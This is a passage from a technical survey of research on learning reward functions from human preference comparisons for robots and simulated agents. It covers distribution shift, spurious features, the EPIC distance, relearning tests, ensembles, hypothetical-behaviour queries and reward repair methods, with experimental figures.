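They then added one input, "scratched", which recorded whether the arm had just made a valid scratch. Performance rose sharply, which shows that the difficulty was in learning the feature, not its weight. Adding the input is an awkward remedy, though, because someone who can write a program to detect a correct scratch has already written most of the reward by hand.

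Scratching is also a hard task for policy search. Erickson and colleagues trained four robots on the true reward for ten million steps, and the best succeeded in 54% of scratching trials with a person who held still, compared with 88% in feeding. But this difficulty does not explain the learned reward's failure here, because policies in Tien and colleagues' own setup solved the task after a million steps of training on the true reward.

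For HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, by contrast, more comparisons were enough to rank good and bad policies correctly, because its true reward is almost all forward speed. Other researchers had taught simulated walking and Atari games with as few as 276 comparisons. Tien and colleagues' three arm tasks, however, all involve moving a tool to a target, so their results may not carry over to every kind of robot task.

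### Wrong answers and larger networks

Tien and colleagues also made the synthetic teacher fallible. It chose between two trajectories with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it was usually right when their true rewards were far apart and often wrong when they were close. If the true rewards differ by 0.1, this teacher picks the better trajectory only 52% of the time.

The fitting method assumes exactly these errors, but the policies still got worse, and adding comparisons made them even worse. Tien and colleagues explain that a larger set of trajectories from the same source contains more near-ties, so both the number and the share of wrong answers rise. Distractors worsened the policies further.

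A reward's accuracy did not show how good the resulting policy would be. Some rewards that ordered 99.5% of held-out comparisons correctly produced worse policies than rewards that were trained on less data and ordered 98.5% correctly.

Larger networks had mixed effects. In the feeding task with 52,326 comparisons, each increase in size improved the policy. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse, and in this case held-out accuracy tended to agree with the result.

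### Comparing rewards directly with EPIC

Training a policy is a slow way to test a reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between two rewards that requires no policy training.

The distance ignores differences that cannot change the best policy. One such difference is scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour the same. Another is potential shaping, which pays a robot for moving to a state with a higher "potential" and charges it for moving back. Over a whole trajectory these payments cancel, apart from a term that depends on the starting state. EPIC removes shaping by replacing each reward R with

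C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the robot takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, γ is the discount, and E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the reward for arriving in s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the sum stays the same.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

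EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards that always rise and fall together have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

The choice of transitions matters because the correlation can only reflect the states included. Tien and colleagues calculated the distance between each learned reward and the true reward twice, once on the states in the feedback data and once on the states that policies reached during optimisation. The table should be read in pairs, since the distances are not comparable from one pair to the next:

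| Learned reward | Distance on feedback states | Distance on optimisation states |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, noisy answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, perfect answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Larger network (three layers of 256 units) | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network (layers of 128 and 64 units) | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Feeding, food unobserved | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Feeding, food observed | 0.165 | 0.309 |

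The reward learned from noisy answers looked closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers on the feedback states, but further from it on the optimisation states. The gap is small, since all four distances correspond to correlations of about 0.95 to 0.97, and the figures are averages over three runs. The change was much larger in the comparison of network sizes, where the larger network's correlation with the true reward fell from about 0.91 on the feedback states to almost exactly zero on the optimisation states. When the food was unobserved, the distance was large on both sets of states, so the problem would have been detectable with EPIC before any training.

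Gleave and colleagues had deliberately built an example of this weakness. For a maze where a point has to move around a wall to a goal, they designed a reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on those from an expert. A reward learned from comparisons was farther from the true reward on the random policy's transitions, at 0.069, but policies trained on it scored −5.57 on the true reward, against −30.4 for those trained on Mirage. Mirage's flaw showed up only on transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which got past the wall and then strayed. There, its distance was 0.397.

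Their main theorem makes the condition explicit. The true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K says how badly the chosen transitions under-represent what the optimised policies do. If a policy spends half its time on a transition that makes up one ten-thousandth of the chosen set, K is at least 5,000, and even a small distance permits a large loss. If the set leaves that transition out altogether, no finite K works and the theorem promises nothing.

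*STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC does not bound the loss as a share of all the reward available, which is the quantity that usually matters. It also proves that two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have an EPIC distance above zero. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes an alternative that uses knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state to avoid evaluating a learned reward on transitions far from its training data.

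EPIC also needs a true reward for comparison, which is usually unavailable when the teacher is a person. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a substitute to a large set of human data, but the substitute could have the same errors as the reward it is meant to check.

### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Tien and colleagues also measured distribution shift, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between how likely each state and action is in one set of behaviour and in another. They estimated it by training a classifier to tell feedback data from the optimised policy's data. If the classifier gives odds of 4 to 1 that a step came from the policy, that step contributes ln 4, or about 1.39. They calculated the divergence in both directions and added the results.

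Bad rewards usually came with larger shifts. In feeding, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward network received the food information and 45.7 when it did not. In scratching, it was 8.6 with the "scratched" input and 15.6 without. In Reacher with the largest dataset, however, noisy answers produced a slightly smaller shift than perfect ones, 6.7 versus 7.4.

An obvious remedy is to penalize the policy for straying. The researchers subtracted a KL penalty from the learned reward at every step, using a classifier they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. They tried penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

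None of them helped, and performance got worse. The classifier was also learned and made its own errors in unfamiliar states, so the policy could gain by finding behaviour that the classifier wrongly scored as familiar. The experiment is evidence against using a fixed classifier as the penalty, but it leaves open whether one that keeps learning as the policy changes would do better. Adding comparisons from the current policy for 50 rounds did not fix the problem either.

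### Size, colour and stated reasons

Later researchers have deliberately built misleading correlations into the data, which makes it easier to see which one a learned reward relies on. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) presents six small grid tasks of this kind, some of which link the right answer to a position or a colour. The most detailed study of robot arms is *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026).

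Their simulated arm faces a large cube and a small one, and the synthetic teacher always prefers the attempt that handles the large one. In training, the large cube is always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the pushing and placing tasks, so within any one task, size and colour explain the comparisons equally well. The researchers then swap the colours and measure accuracy again.

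The method, ReCouPLe, attaches a reason to each comparison, here "the cube is larger". It represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, and a fixed language model turns the task description and the reason into lists of the same length. To compute the reward, ReCouPLe multiplies each number in the trajectory's list by the matching number in the task's list and adds the results. It then splits this reward into a part that lies along the direction of the reason and a remainder.

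An example with two numbers shows the effect of the split. Suppose the first number stands for size, the second for redness, and their task weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Handling a large red cube is (1, 1) and scores 1.4, while handling a small blue cube is (0, 0) and scores 0. This order is correct, so an ordinary fit can produce these weights. When the colors are swapped, the large blue cube is (1, 0) and scores 0.6, while the small red cube is (0, 1) and scores 0.8, so the reward ranks the wrong cube higher.

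The reason "larger" points along the first number, so ReCouPLe requires the size part alone, 0.6 against 0, to explain the teacher's choice. It also penalizes any difference in the remainder, here by (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Training reduces this penalty by changing how the network represents trajectories, until redness no longer separates the two attempts. A second, looser version requires only that the reason explain more of the difference than the remainder does.

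Hwang and colleagues gave the reward either a list of numbers, including each cube's size and colour, or camera images. The accuracies below are averages over three runs, and the ReCouPLe figures are for the strict version trained on all four tasks:

| Input and task | No reasons, one task, original colours | No reasons, one task, swapped | No reasons, four tasks, swapped | ReCouPLe, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
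| Numbers: pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Numbers: push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Numbers: place | 100% | 83.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Numbers: pull | 100% | 86.7% | 90.7% | 86.0% |
| Images: pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Images: push | 100% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Images: place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Images: pull | 100% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

The most extreme result came from the pulling task with images, where the learned reward's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the reward had learned to follow colour almost without exception. Training on all four tasks recovered some of the lost accuracy even without reasons, because "red is better" holds in only two of them. Adding reasons improved accuracy a great deal with images but much less with numbers, where accuracy on the pulling task was slightly lower than without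 reasons.

Adding reasons helped more than adding comparisons from the same confounded source. In the picking task with numerical input and two training tasks, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy after the swap from 57.3% to 69.3% without reasons, and from 73.3% to 91.3% with them. With 1,000 comparisons per task, ReCouPLe reached 82.0% when every comparison had a reason and still reached 78.3% when only a quarter did.

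A program generated these reasons, and in the cube tasks they always named the feature that mattered. People may give vague or mistaken reasons. In a harder test, Hwang and colleagues tied the teacher's choices to the colour of the background and drew the reasons at random from several that fitted each comparison, favouring the most important. When they swapped the backgrounds, an ordinary reward for pushing a puck was right 23.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the looser version of ReCouPLe and 71.3% for the strict version. The strict version probably did worse than the looser one because trajectories in this test also differed in relevant ways that the stated reason left out.

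The policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards generally succeeded more often too, but they learned from recorded attempts that the reward had scored, so they had little opportunity to find states where the reward was too high, as the spinning arm did. Hwang and colleagues chose the distribution shift in advance by swapping two colours, whereas in Tien and colleagues' experiments the optimisation produced the shift. A reason such as "the fingertip is closer to the target" might remove the bonus for spinning, but neither study tested this.

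*Masked IRL* (2025) applies a related idea to demonstrations. A language model reads the person's instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter. Training then discourages the reward from depending on the rest.

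## Experiments that vary which behaviour people judge

Tien and colleagues made nearly all their comparisons by replacing some of a skilled policy's actions with random ones. Other researchers have varied the kind of behaviour compared. The 2017 experiment that used only early feedback had shown that a learned reward can fail because the data contain too little competent behaviour. Researchers later found that it can also fail because the data contain little except competent behaviour.

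### Training a new policy on a finished reward

When a teacher gives feedback throughout training, the policy and the learned reward develop together. Researchers usually report how well that policy performs, but good performance does not show that the final reward could train another policy.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine video games. They took the learned reward from their best run of each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than the one trained alongside the reward, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed. They saw lasting exploitation of this kind only when the reward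 was frozen.

Five years later, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to this test, which they call relearning. The sampler is the policy that supplies clips during reward learning. Once reward learning ends, they freeze the reward and use it to train a second policy, the relearner, from random weights. They then score the relearner on the true reward.

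Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. In every condition, a synthetic teacher answered 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round, or one million to eight million over a whole run. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

More training between rounds made the samplers better but the relearners worse. Anyone who looked only at the samplers would have concluded that the longest training gave the best reward.

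The clips used in the comparisons may explain this. A sampler with eight million steps soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. With one million steps, the clips are spread much more evenly from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward fitted to the longer run's clips becomes accurate about good running but unreliable about the stages that lead up to it. The sampler has already passed those stages under earlier versions of the reward, but a relearner starts by flailing and can improve only if the frozen reward gives slightly better flailing a higher score.

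This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Rebalancing the clips while keeping the training time fixed would test it directly. Test accuracy on comparisons from the same run would not reveal the problem.

Someone who needs one robot to do one task in one place can keep the sampler and discard the reward, so they don't need a reward that can train a second policy. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has learned a policy and only used a reward to get there. People often want the reward itself, for instance to train a different robot or to use a stronger learning algorithm later.

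### High reward in a room nobody visited

HalfCheetah has too many states to inspect the reward at each one, so McKinney and colleagues also built a 20-by-20 grid, which a wall divides into an inside and an outside room. A gap two cells wide connects the rooms. The true reward favours staying inside, and the samplers mostly did, so few of the 2,500 comparisons showed the outside room.

The learned reward was a small network that took the agent's cell as input. It gave some outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell, although no feedback supported this. The researchers call these errors "reward delusions", much as Cabi and colleagues had called the false rewards on their robot arm. Over 20 runs, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and got close to zero reward.

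The researchers then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs. With the ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

Averaging reward networks can keep the best policy inside. Suppose each network gives the inside cells a reward of 2, and gives 200 unvisited outside cells random values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 200 values will typically be about 2.7, so the best policy under a single network goes outside. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 1/√5, or about 0.45. The highest outside value is then typically about 1.2, so the best policy stays inside.

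The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In the simplified feeding example, all five networks might output rewards that keep rising behind the head, in which case their average would rise too.

The ensemble hardly changed how the samplers performed, so an ordinary evaluation would have found no reason to use one.

McKinney and colleagues caution that these results may not extend to other settings. HalfCheetah's true reward is simple, and learning might fail for other reasons on a harder task. The remedies that worked here, an ensemble and less sampler training, might not work at a larger scale. In one small task, a 10-by-10 grid with one rewarded corner, longer sampler training did not make the relearners worse, even though it increased the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one. The researchers suggest that in such a simple grid the sampler either finds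 the best policy in every round or fails to explore at all, so performance is unlikely to decline gradually.

### Asking about behaviour the robot has not tried

An ensemble makes high scores in the unvisited room less likely, but nobody has judged behaviour there. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a way to get such judgments. Its method, ReQueST, generates imaginary behaviour for a person to judge before the robot acts on the learned reward.

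It needs a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A program then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful a judgment of the trajectory would be, and p is the trajectory's probability under the environment model. A large λ keeps the imaginary behaviour realistic but can rule out stranger behaviour that may be more informative.

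There are four versions of J, and each produces its own kind of query:

- Behaviour on which an ensemble of rewards disagrees most, because an answer there is likely to change the fit.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which brings exploits to light if the prediction is wrong.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger that ordinary operation would rarely produce.
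- Behaviour as far as possible from anything already labeled, whatever its predicted reward.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program then refits the reward and searches again. In these experiments, a program gave the labels instead of a person.

One experiment used a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training, the agent started in the lower left, where it had no reason to go near the trap. During testing, it started in the upper right and had to get around the trap to reach the goal.

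The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right into the goal, and the first learned reward kept rising in that direction past the goal. An agent optimising that reward would have overshot the goal, as the feeding arm overshot the mouth. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and the refitted reward no longer rose there.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with asking people only about real behaviour in the training environment, either random or chosen to maximise the current reward. With both alternatives, the agent never succeeded in the test and the learned reward identified none of the unsafe states. ReQueST's reward identified all of them, and its agent never entered the trap. A chart in DeepMind's summary of the work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), shows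 that ReQueST's agent reached the goal roughly 60 to 80% of the time.

The experiment's design favoured ReQueST, because the researchers placed the trap where the other methods would rarely sample, wrote the movement rule by hand, and let each query put the agent anywhere on the map. When they tested the agent from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than asking people about the agent's real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. With no distribution shift between training and test, questions about remote places use up answers that would be more useful for places near the goal.

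A car-racing game was a harder test, because the program saw only images and had to learn the environment model from random driving. ReQueST earned more true reward than either alternative, even though the start was the same in training and testing. The alternatives rarely left the road, so they provided few examples of unsafe driving from which to learn the reward. Leaving out the lowest-reward queries did the most harm in this game, whereas on the map only leaving out the disagreement queries did any. Realism also mattered more in the game, because the search produced images that a person could not have interpreted when it could depart from the environment model. The researchers therefore limited the search to behaviour that was possible under the model.

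Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a network could learn to predict its images. One contractor then spent eight hours sketching reward curves for 500 imaginary clips of random behaviour, and another two hours on 200 clips optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

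The agent collected two apples on average. Counting the contractors' own falls during exploration, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The agent was about as safe when the environment model was trained only on recordings without a fall. The contractors gave negative scores for approaching the edge, so they probably did not need to see a fall to train the reward to penalise falling.

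The contractors' sketches also had a different kind of flaw. They rose as the agent approached an apple, so the agent would have scored highest by standing next to one and never eating it. Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for the moment when a nearby apple disappears. Asking the contractors to judge more behaviour would not have fixed the flaw, because their instructions made closeness valuable.

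The environment model took 16 times as many hours as the reward did. Environment models are also hard to build from comparisons. *RENEW*, a 2026 paper on repairing environment models with preferences, reports an experiment in small simulated games with a synthetic teacher. A model trained on about one million comparisons was roughly as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

### Choosing comparisons from a fixed set of recordings

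Sometimes all the behaviour comes from recordings, so researchers can choose only which ones to compare. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tests whether that choice matters when a distractor feature correlates with success in the data.

In three grid tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success perfectly, so a reward for still water fits the recordings as well as a reward for reaching the goal. But an agent that optimises the still-water reward can stop anywhere, even if it hasn't reached the goal.

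A few recordings of an agent standing still in the wrong place would be enough to distinguish the two. But the researchers limited low-scoring recordings to 10% of the data, reasoning that people rarely collect many failures when failures are expensive. In the other three tasks, success goes with a particular position or colour in 90% of the training cases, but this link no longer holds in testing.

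The researchers' method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks the new recording whose place in the list should reveal most about the reward network's weights, then asks people to compare it with others on the list until its place is clear. If A beats B and B beats C, the program adds "A beats C" without asking. A list of 30 recordings gives up to 435 ordered pairs, so one recording of an agent standing still in the wrong place can contribute dozens of comparisons that contradict the still-water reward.

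All methods could ask the same number of questions, 300 in the easier tasks and 600 in the two harder ones. The table gives the average true reward over five runs. The p-value is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if IMPEC were really no better than random selection:

| Task | Misleading feature | Random comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Still water | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
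| Moving obstacles | Still water | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moved | Goal's position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | Key's colour | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Door's position | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

Only one of these differences would be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A run also tends to learn either the right goal or the misleading one, which can't be seen from the averages. In a separate test with 25 runs of each method, six runs failed with random comparisons and two failed with IMPEC. Two older methods of picking informative pairs one at a time were often no better than random selection.

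In the task with the moved goal, where the evidence is strongest, IMPEC's comparisons covered 405 different recordings and the randomly selected ones covered 538. IMPEC therefore produced the better reward from less varied behaviour, but with more comparisons linking the recordings (791, against 594 for random selection). Random selection could catch up with enough data. In one test, its results became as consistent as IMPEC's once it had 1,500 comparisons, whereas IMPEC used 300 questions.

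The researchers kept the teacher's error rate low, and they warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to mistakes. One wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place, and the program then derives more wrong comparisons from that placement.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

People often have a rough reward before they collect any feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward with a known flaw and use comparisons to learn a correction, g, which they add to it:

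repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

Their clearest example is a grid where an agent should water every tomato by visiting it. One cell contains a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but the hand-written reward also gives the agent credit for being at the sprinkler. The best policy under the hand-written reward goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

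A reward learned from scratch, without the hand-written one, also failed. After 1,800 comparisons, it gave credit for standing on any tomato's cell. This fitted the data well because the trajectory that visited more tomatoes always won the comparison. But the agent that optimised this reward stayed at one tomato and collected the credit repeatedly.

Learning a correction from the policy's own behaviour fails differently. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) got good results with this approach on simulated robot tasks such as opening a door. In the tomato grid, the policy heads for the sprinkler, so the teacher compares only trips to the sprinkler. Three tomatoes lie on the way, and the teacher prefers trips that pass more of them, so the correction raises the reward around those three. The next policy returns to the same area, and further comparisons raise the reward there again. No clip ever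 shows the tomatoes in the top half of the grid, so more answers do not help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robot tasks went better because the starting rewards in those tasks already led the robot towards the real goal.

The paper's own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), makes two changes. The first compares the current policy with a separate reference policy, such as one that copies a few demonstrations. In the tomato grid, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes, none of them on the way to the sprinkler. This is far from ideal, but better than standing at the sprinkler.

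This alone was not enough. When the reference wins a comparison, the usual fit can either lower the reward for the sprinkler or raise the reward for the reference's route. It raised the reward for the route, and the agent learned to copy the reference and ignore the tomatoes on the right.

The second change makes the fit prefer lowering the loser's reward. PBRR adds two penalties to the usual loss:

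loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(winner)²

The first average covers pairs that the hand-written reward already ordered correctly, and penalizes any correction to either behaviour's score. The second covers pairs it ordered wrongly, and penalizes corrections to the score of the behaviour people preferred. Lowering the other behaviour's score is therefore the least penalized way to fix a wrong order. Both penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, in case the hand-written reward was too low somewhere.

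Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to the sprinkler, 3 to the reference's route and 6 to a route nobody has tried. The teacher prefers the reference's route to the sprinkler. If fitting the reward to this preference raises the reference's route to 11, the next policy copies that route and never tries the untested one. If it instead lowers the sprinkler to 2, the untested route scores highest, so the next policy takes it and the teacher can judge it.

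In the same example, PBRR can stop too soon. If the third route beats the reference, the scores of 6 and 3 already agree with the teacher, so the correction stays as it is. A fourth route might be the best of all, but if the hand-written reward gives it only 5, the policy never takes it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give such a case. They also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference, given error-free answers and some further assumptions. A version with extra exploration has stronger guarantees, but they did not use it in their main experiments because the calculation is intractable for complex rewards.

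PBRR was tested on the tomato grid and on simulations of highway traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic rules, with a program supplying all the feedback. In the traffic task, the hand-written reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and self-driving cars maximised it by blocking the on-ramp so no vehicles could join the highway. Over nine runs per task, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative at some point in all the tasks except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR once feedback had begun.

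The quality of the reference policy mattered little. A policy with random weights worked about as well as the intended one. The researchers conclude that a reference policy's usefulness depends on how much behaviour it adds to that of the current policy. The hand-written reward, however, did have to contain some information. When the researchers replaced it with a random network in the tomato grid, PBRR could not repair the network.

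They also ran McKinney and colleagues' test on the other three tasks. Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance. But the insulin policy got worse with much longer training, so a longer search could still find errors that the comparisons had missed.

### More coverage or less harm

New feedback that covers only a narrow range of behaviour can also damage a reward that was working. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) started with a simulated arm that could close a drawer, then retrained its reward on 200 comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right. After ordinary retraining, the reward was high in only a small region on that side. A robot could score well by pushing the table from the right and leaving the drawer open.

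Their remedy limits how much the reward can change. They freeze the original network and learn a small addition to each layer, the product of two thin matrices. Between two layers of 256 units, this leaves 8,192 adjustable parameters, compared with 65,536 in ordinary retraining. They tested this method on Spot, a four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person and now had to keep to one side. The robot succeeded in 65% of 20 trials with the restricted update and 10% with ordinary retraining. A third method, which generates extra training data from the comparisons, reached 75% but came close to hitting the person in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the restricted update.

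The obvious alternative is to retrain on the old and new comparisons together, which restores the coverage that the new ones lack but requires someone to have kept the old data. In a simulated button-pressing task with 200 new comparisons, this preserved the original skill about as well as the restricted update did. It scored 1,035 on the original reward, compared with 1,044 for the restricted update and 210 for ordinary retraining.

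Continuing feedback, ReQueST's imaginary behaviour and PBRR's reference policy all show a teacher behaviour that has not yet been judged, so the teacher can correct the reward for it. IMPEC instead makes better use of the existing recordings, so it would not help if none of them showed still water in the wrong place.

Ensembles and restricted updates make a policy less likely to be steered by falsely high rewards, but they add no new human judgments, so the reward is still a guess in places people haven't judged. Reducing that risk was enough in the two-room grid because the unvisited room was worse. If the best cell had been in that room, averaging five networks would not have revealed it.

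## Navigation costs learned from a few examples

Mobile robots often reach terrain that was missing from their training data. The learned cost function still assigns this terrain a cost, and the planner routes the robot across it if that cost is low. Some researchers make the robot cautious where the data don't determine the cost. Others try to supply the missing information, for example from hand-written rules or from maps that the robot completes later in the drive.

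### Lava that the designer forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a mobile robot. The robot should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice expects only these kinds of ground, so her reward leaves out lava. When the shortest route on a later map crosses lava, the robot drives into it.

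Alice wrote this reward by hand, and no one fitted it to feedback. The example still bears on learned rewards because of how the researchers repair it. They treat Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants, just as a demonstration or a comparison is evidence. They assume that she is more likely to write a formula if it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(written weights, given true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

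The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for Alice's skill at writing rewards. The training map contains no lava, so the robot's behaviour there earns the same true reward whether a cell of lava is worth −10, 0 or 10. All three values therefore explain Alice's formula equally well.

Calculating these probabilities exactly would require solving a planning problem for every formula Alice might have written. In one shortcut, the researchers plan a route on the training map with her formula, pretend that she demonstrated it β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the result. Real demonstrations on that map would leave the value of lava just as uncertain.

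In one of their tests, the researchers did fit a linear reward, using 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, worth 1, 0.1 and −0.2 respectively. The robot perceived each cell as 50 numbers, none of which indicated lava on its own. Because the examples included no lava, the fitted reward gave it an arbitrary value.

Knowing that the value of lava is uncertain helps only if the robot plans differently because of it. Suppose each step costs 0.1. The direct route takes 10 steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes 16. Alice's reward gives these routes −1.0 and −1.6, so the robot goes direct. Now take three equally likely values for a cell of lava:

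| Value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | −1.6 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Average | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Worst | −3.0 | −1.6 |

A robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava. A robot that maximises the worst score takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on simulated grid maps that were 5% lava. It reliably kept the robot off the lava when each terrain type had its own input, and it worked almost as well when the reward was fitted to raw observations. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as target, dirt or grass and the reward used only those labels. The robot then had to infer a linear reward that explained behaviour planned on the labelled terrain, and estimate how uncertain that reward was. The researchers found that finding a reward that explained the behaviour was considerably easier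 with raw observations.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would steer around a giant pot of gold as readily as around lava. They expected the robot to make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea. Both papers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of given features. If a robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would come close to the true reward, so the inference could not find that reward.

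### Two simulated tasks with very few comparisons

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied similar reasoning to rewards learned from comparisons.

Their TrashBot is a simulated robot that moves around a white area with a gray border. It should pick up trash and stay out of the gray. Whenever it collects a piece of trash, a new one appears in the white area. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to make demonstrations and ranked three pairs of them. The first pair was meant to teach that picking up trash is good, the second that entering the gray is bad, and the third that collecting more trash and spending less time in the gray are better.

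The learned reward was a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features: being in the gray area, being in the white area, and picking up trash. Time in the white area correlated strongly with winning a comparison, although it was not why the researcher preferred the winning attempts.

The second task uses Reacher, a two-link arm that has to bring its tip to a target. Javed and colleagues added a large circle to the plane to represent a part of the table where the arm might break something or damage itself. They ranked six demonstrations of varying quality by true reward and gave the learner the five comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. In all six, the circle was far from the target and the arm never entered it. The researchers then trained and tested policies with the target in random places, so the circle was sometimes in the way. The reward for this task had two features, being at the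 target and being in the circle.

The table gives averages per attempt, with 100 steps in a TrashBot attempt and 200 in a Reacher attempt:

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in gray area | Steps at Reacher target | Steps in Reacher circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| Adversarial imitation | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Risk-averse adversarial imitation | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
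| Best-fit reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Average of sampled rewards | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Hedging over sampled rewards | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The Reacher figures vary widely. The best-fit reward's mean of 28.4 steps has a standard deviation of 37.7, and the researchers trained only three policies with each method.

### Hedging over many possible rewards

The best-fit reward is the set of weights that makes the teacher's answers most probable. With three comparisons, many other sets explain the answers almost as well. Javed and colleagues drew 20 of them by posterior sampling. The program starts with one set of weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that makes the answers more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. Over 20,000 steps, the program spends most of its time on weights that explain the answers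 well. The spread of the weights it visits shows how much uncertainty about the weights remains, given the answers.

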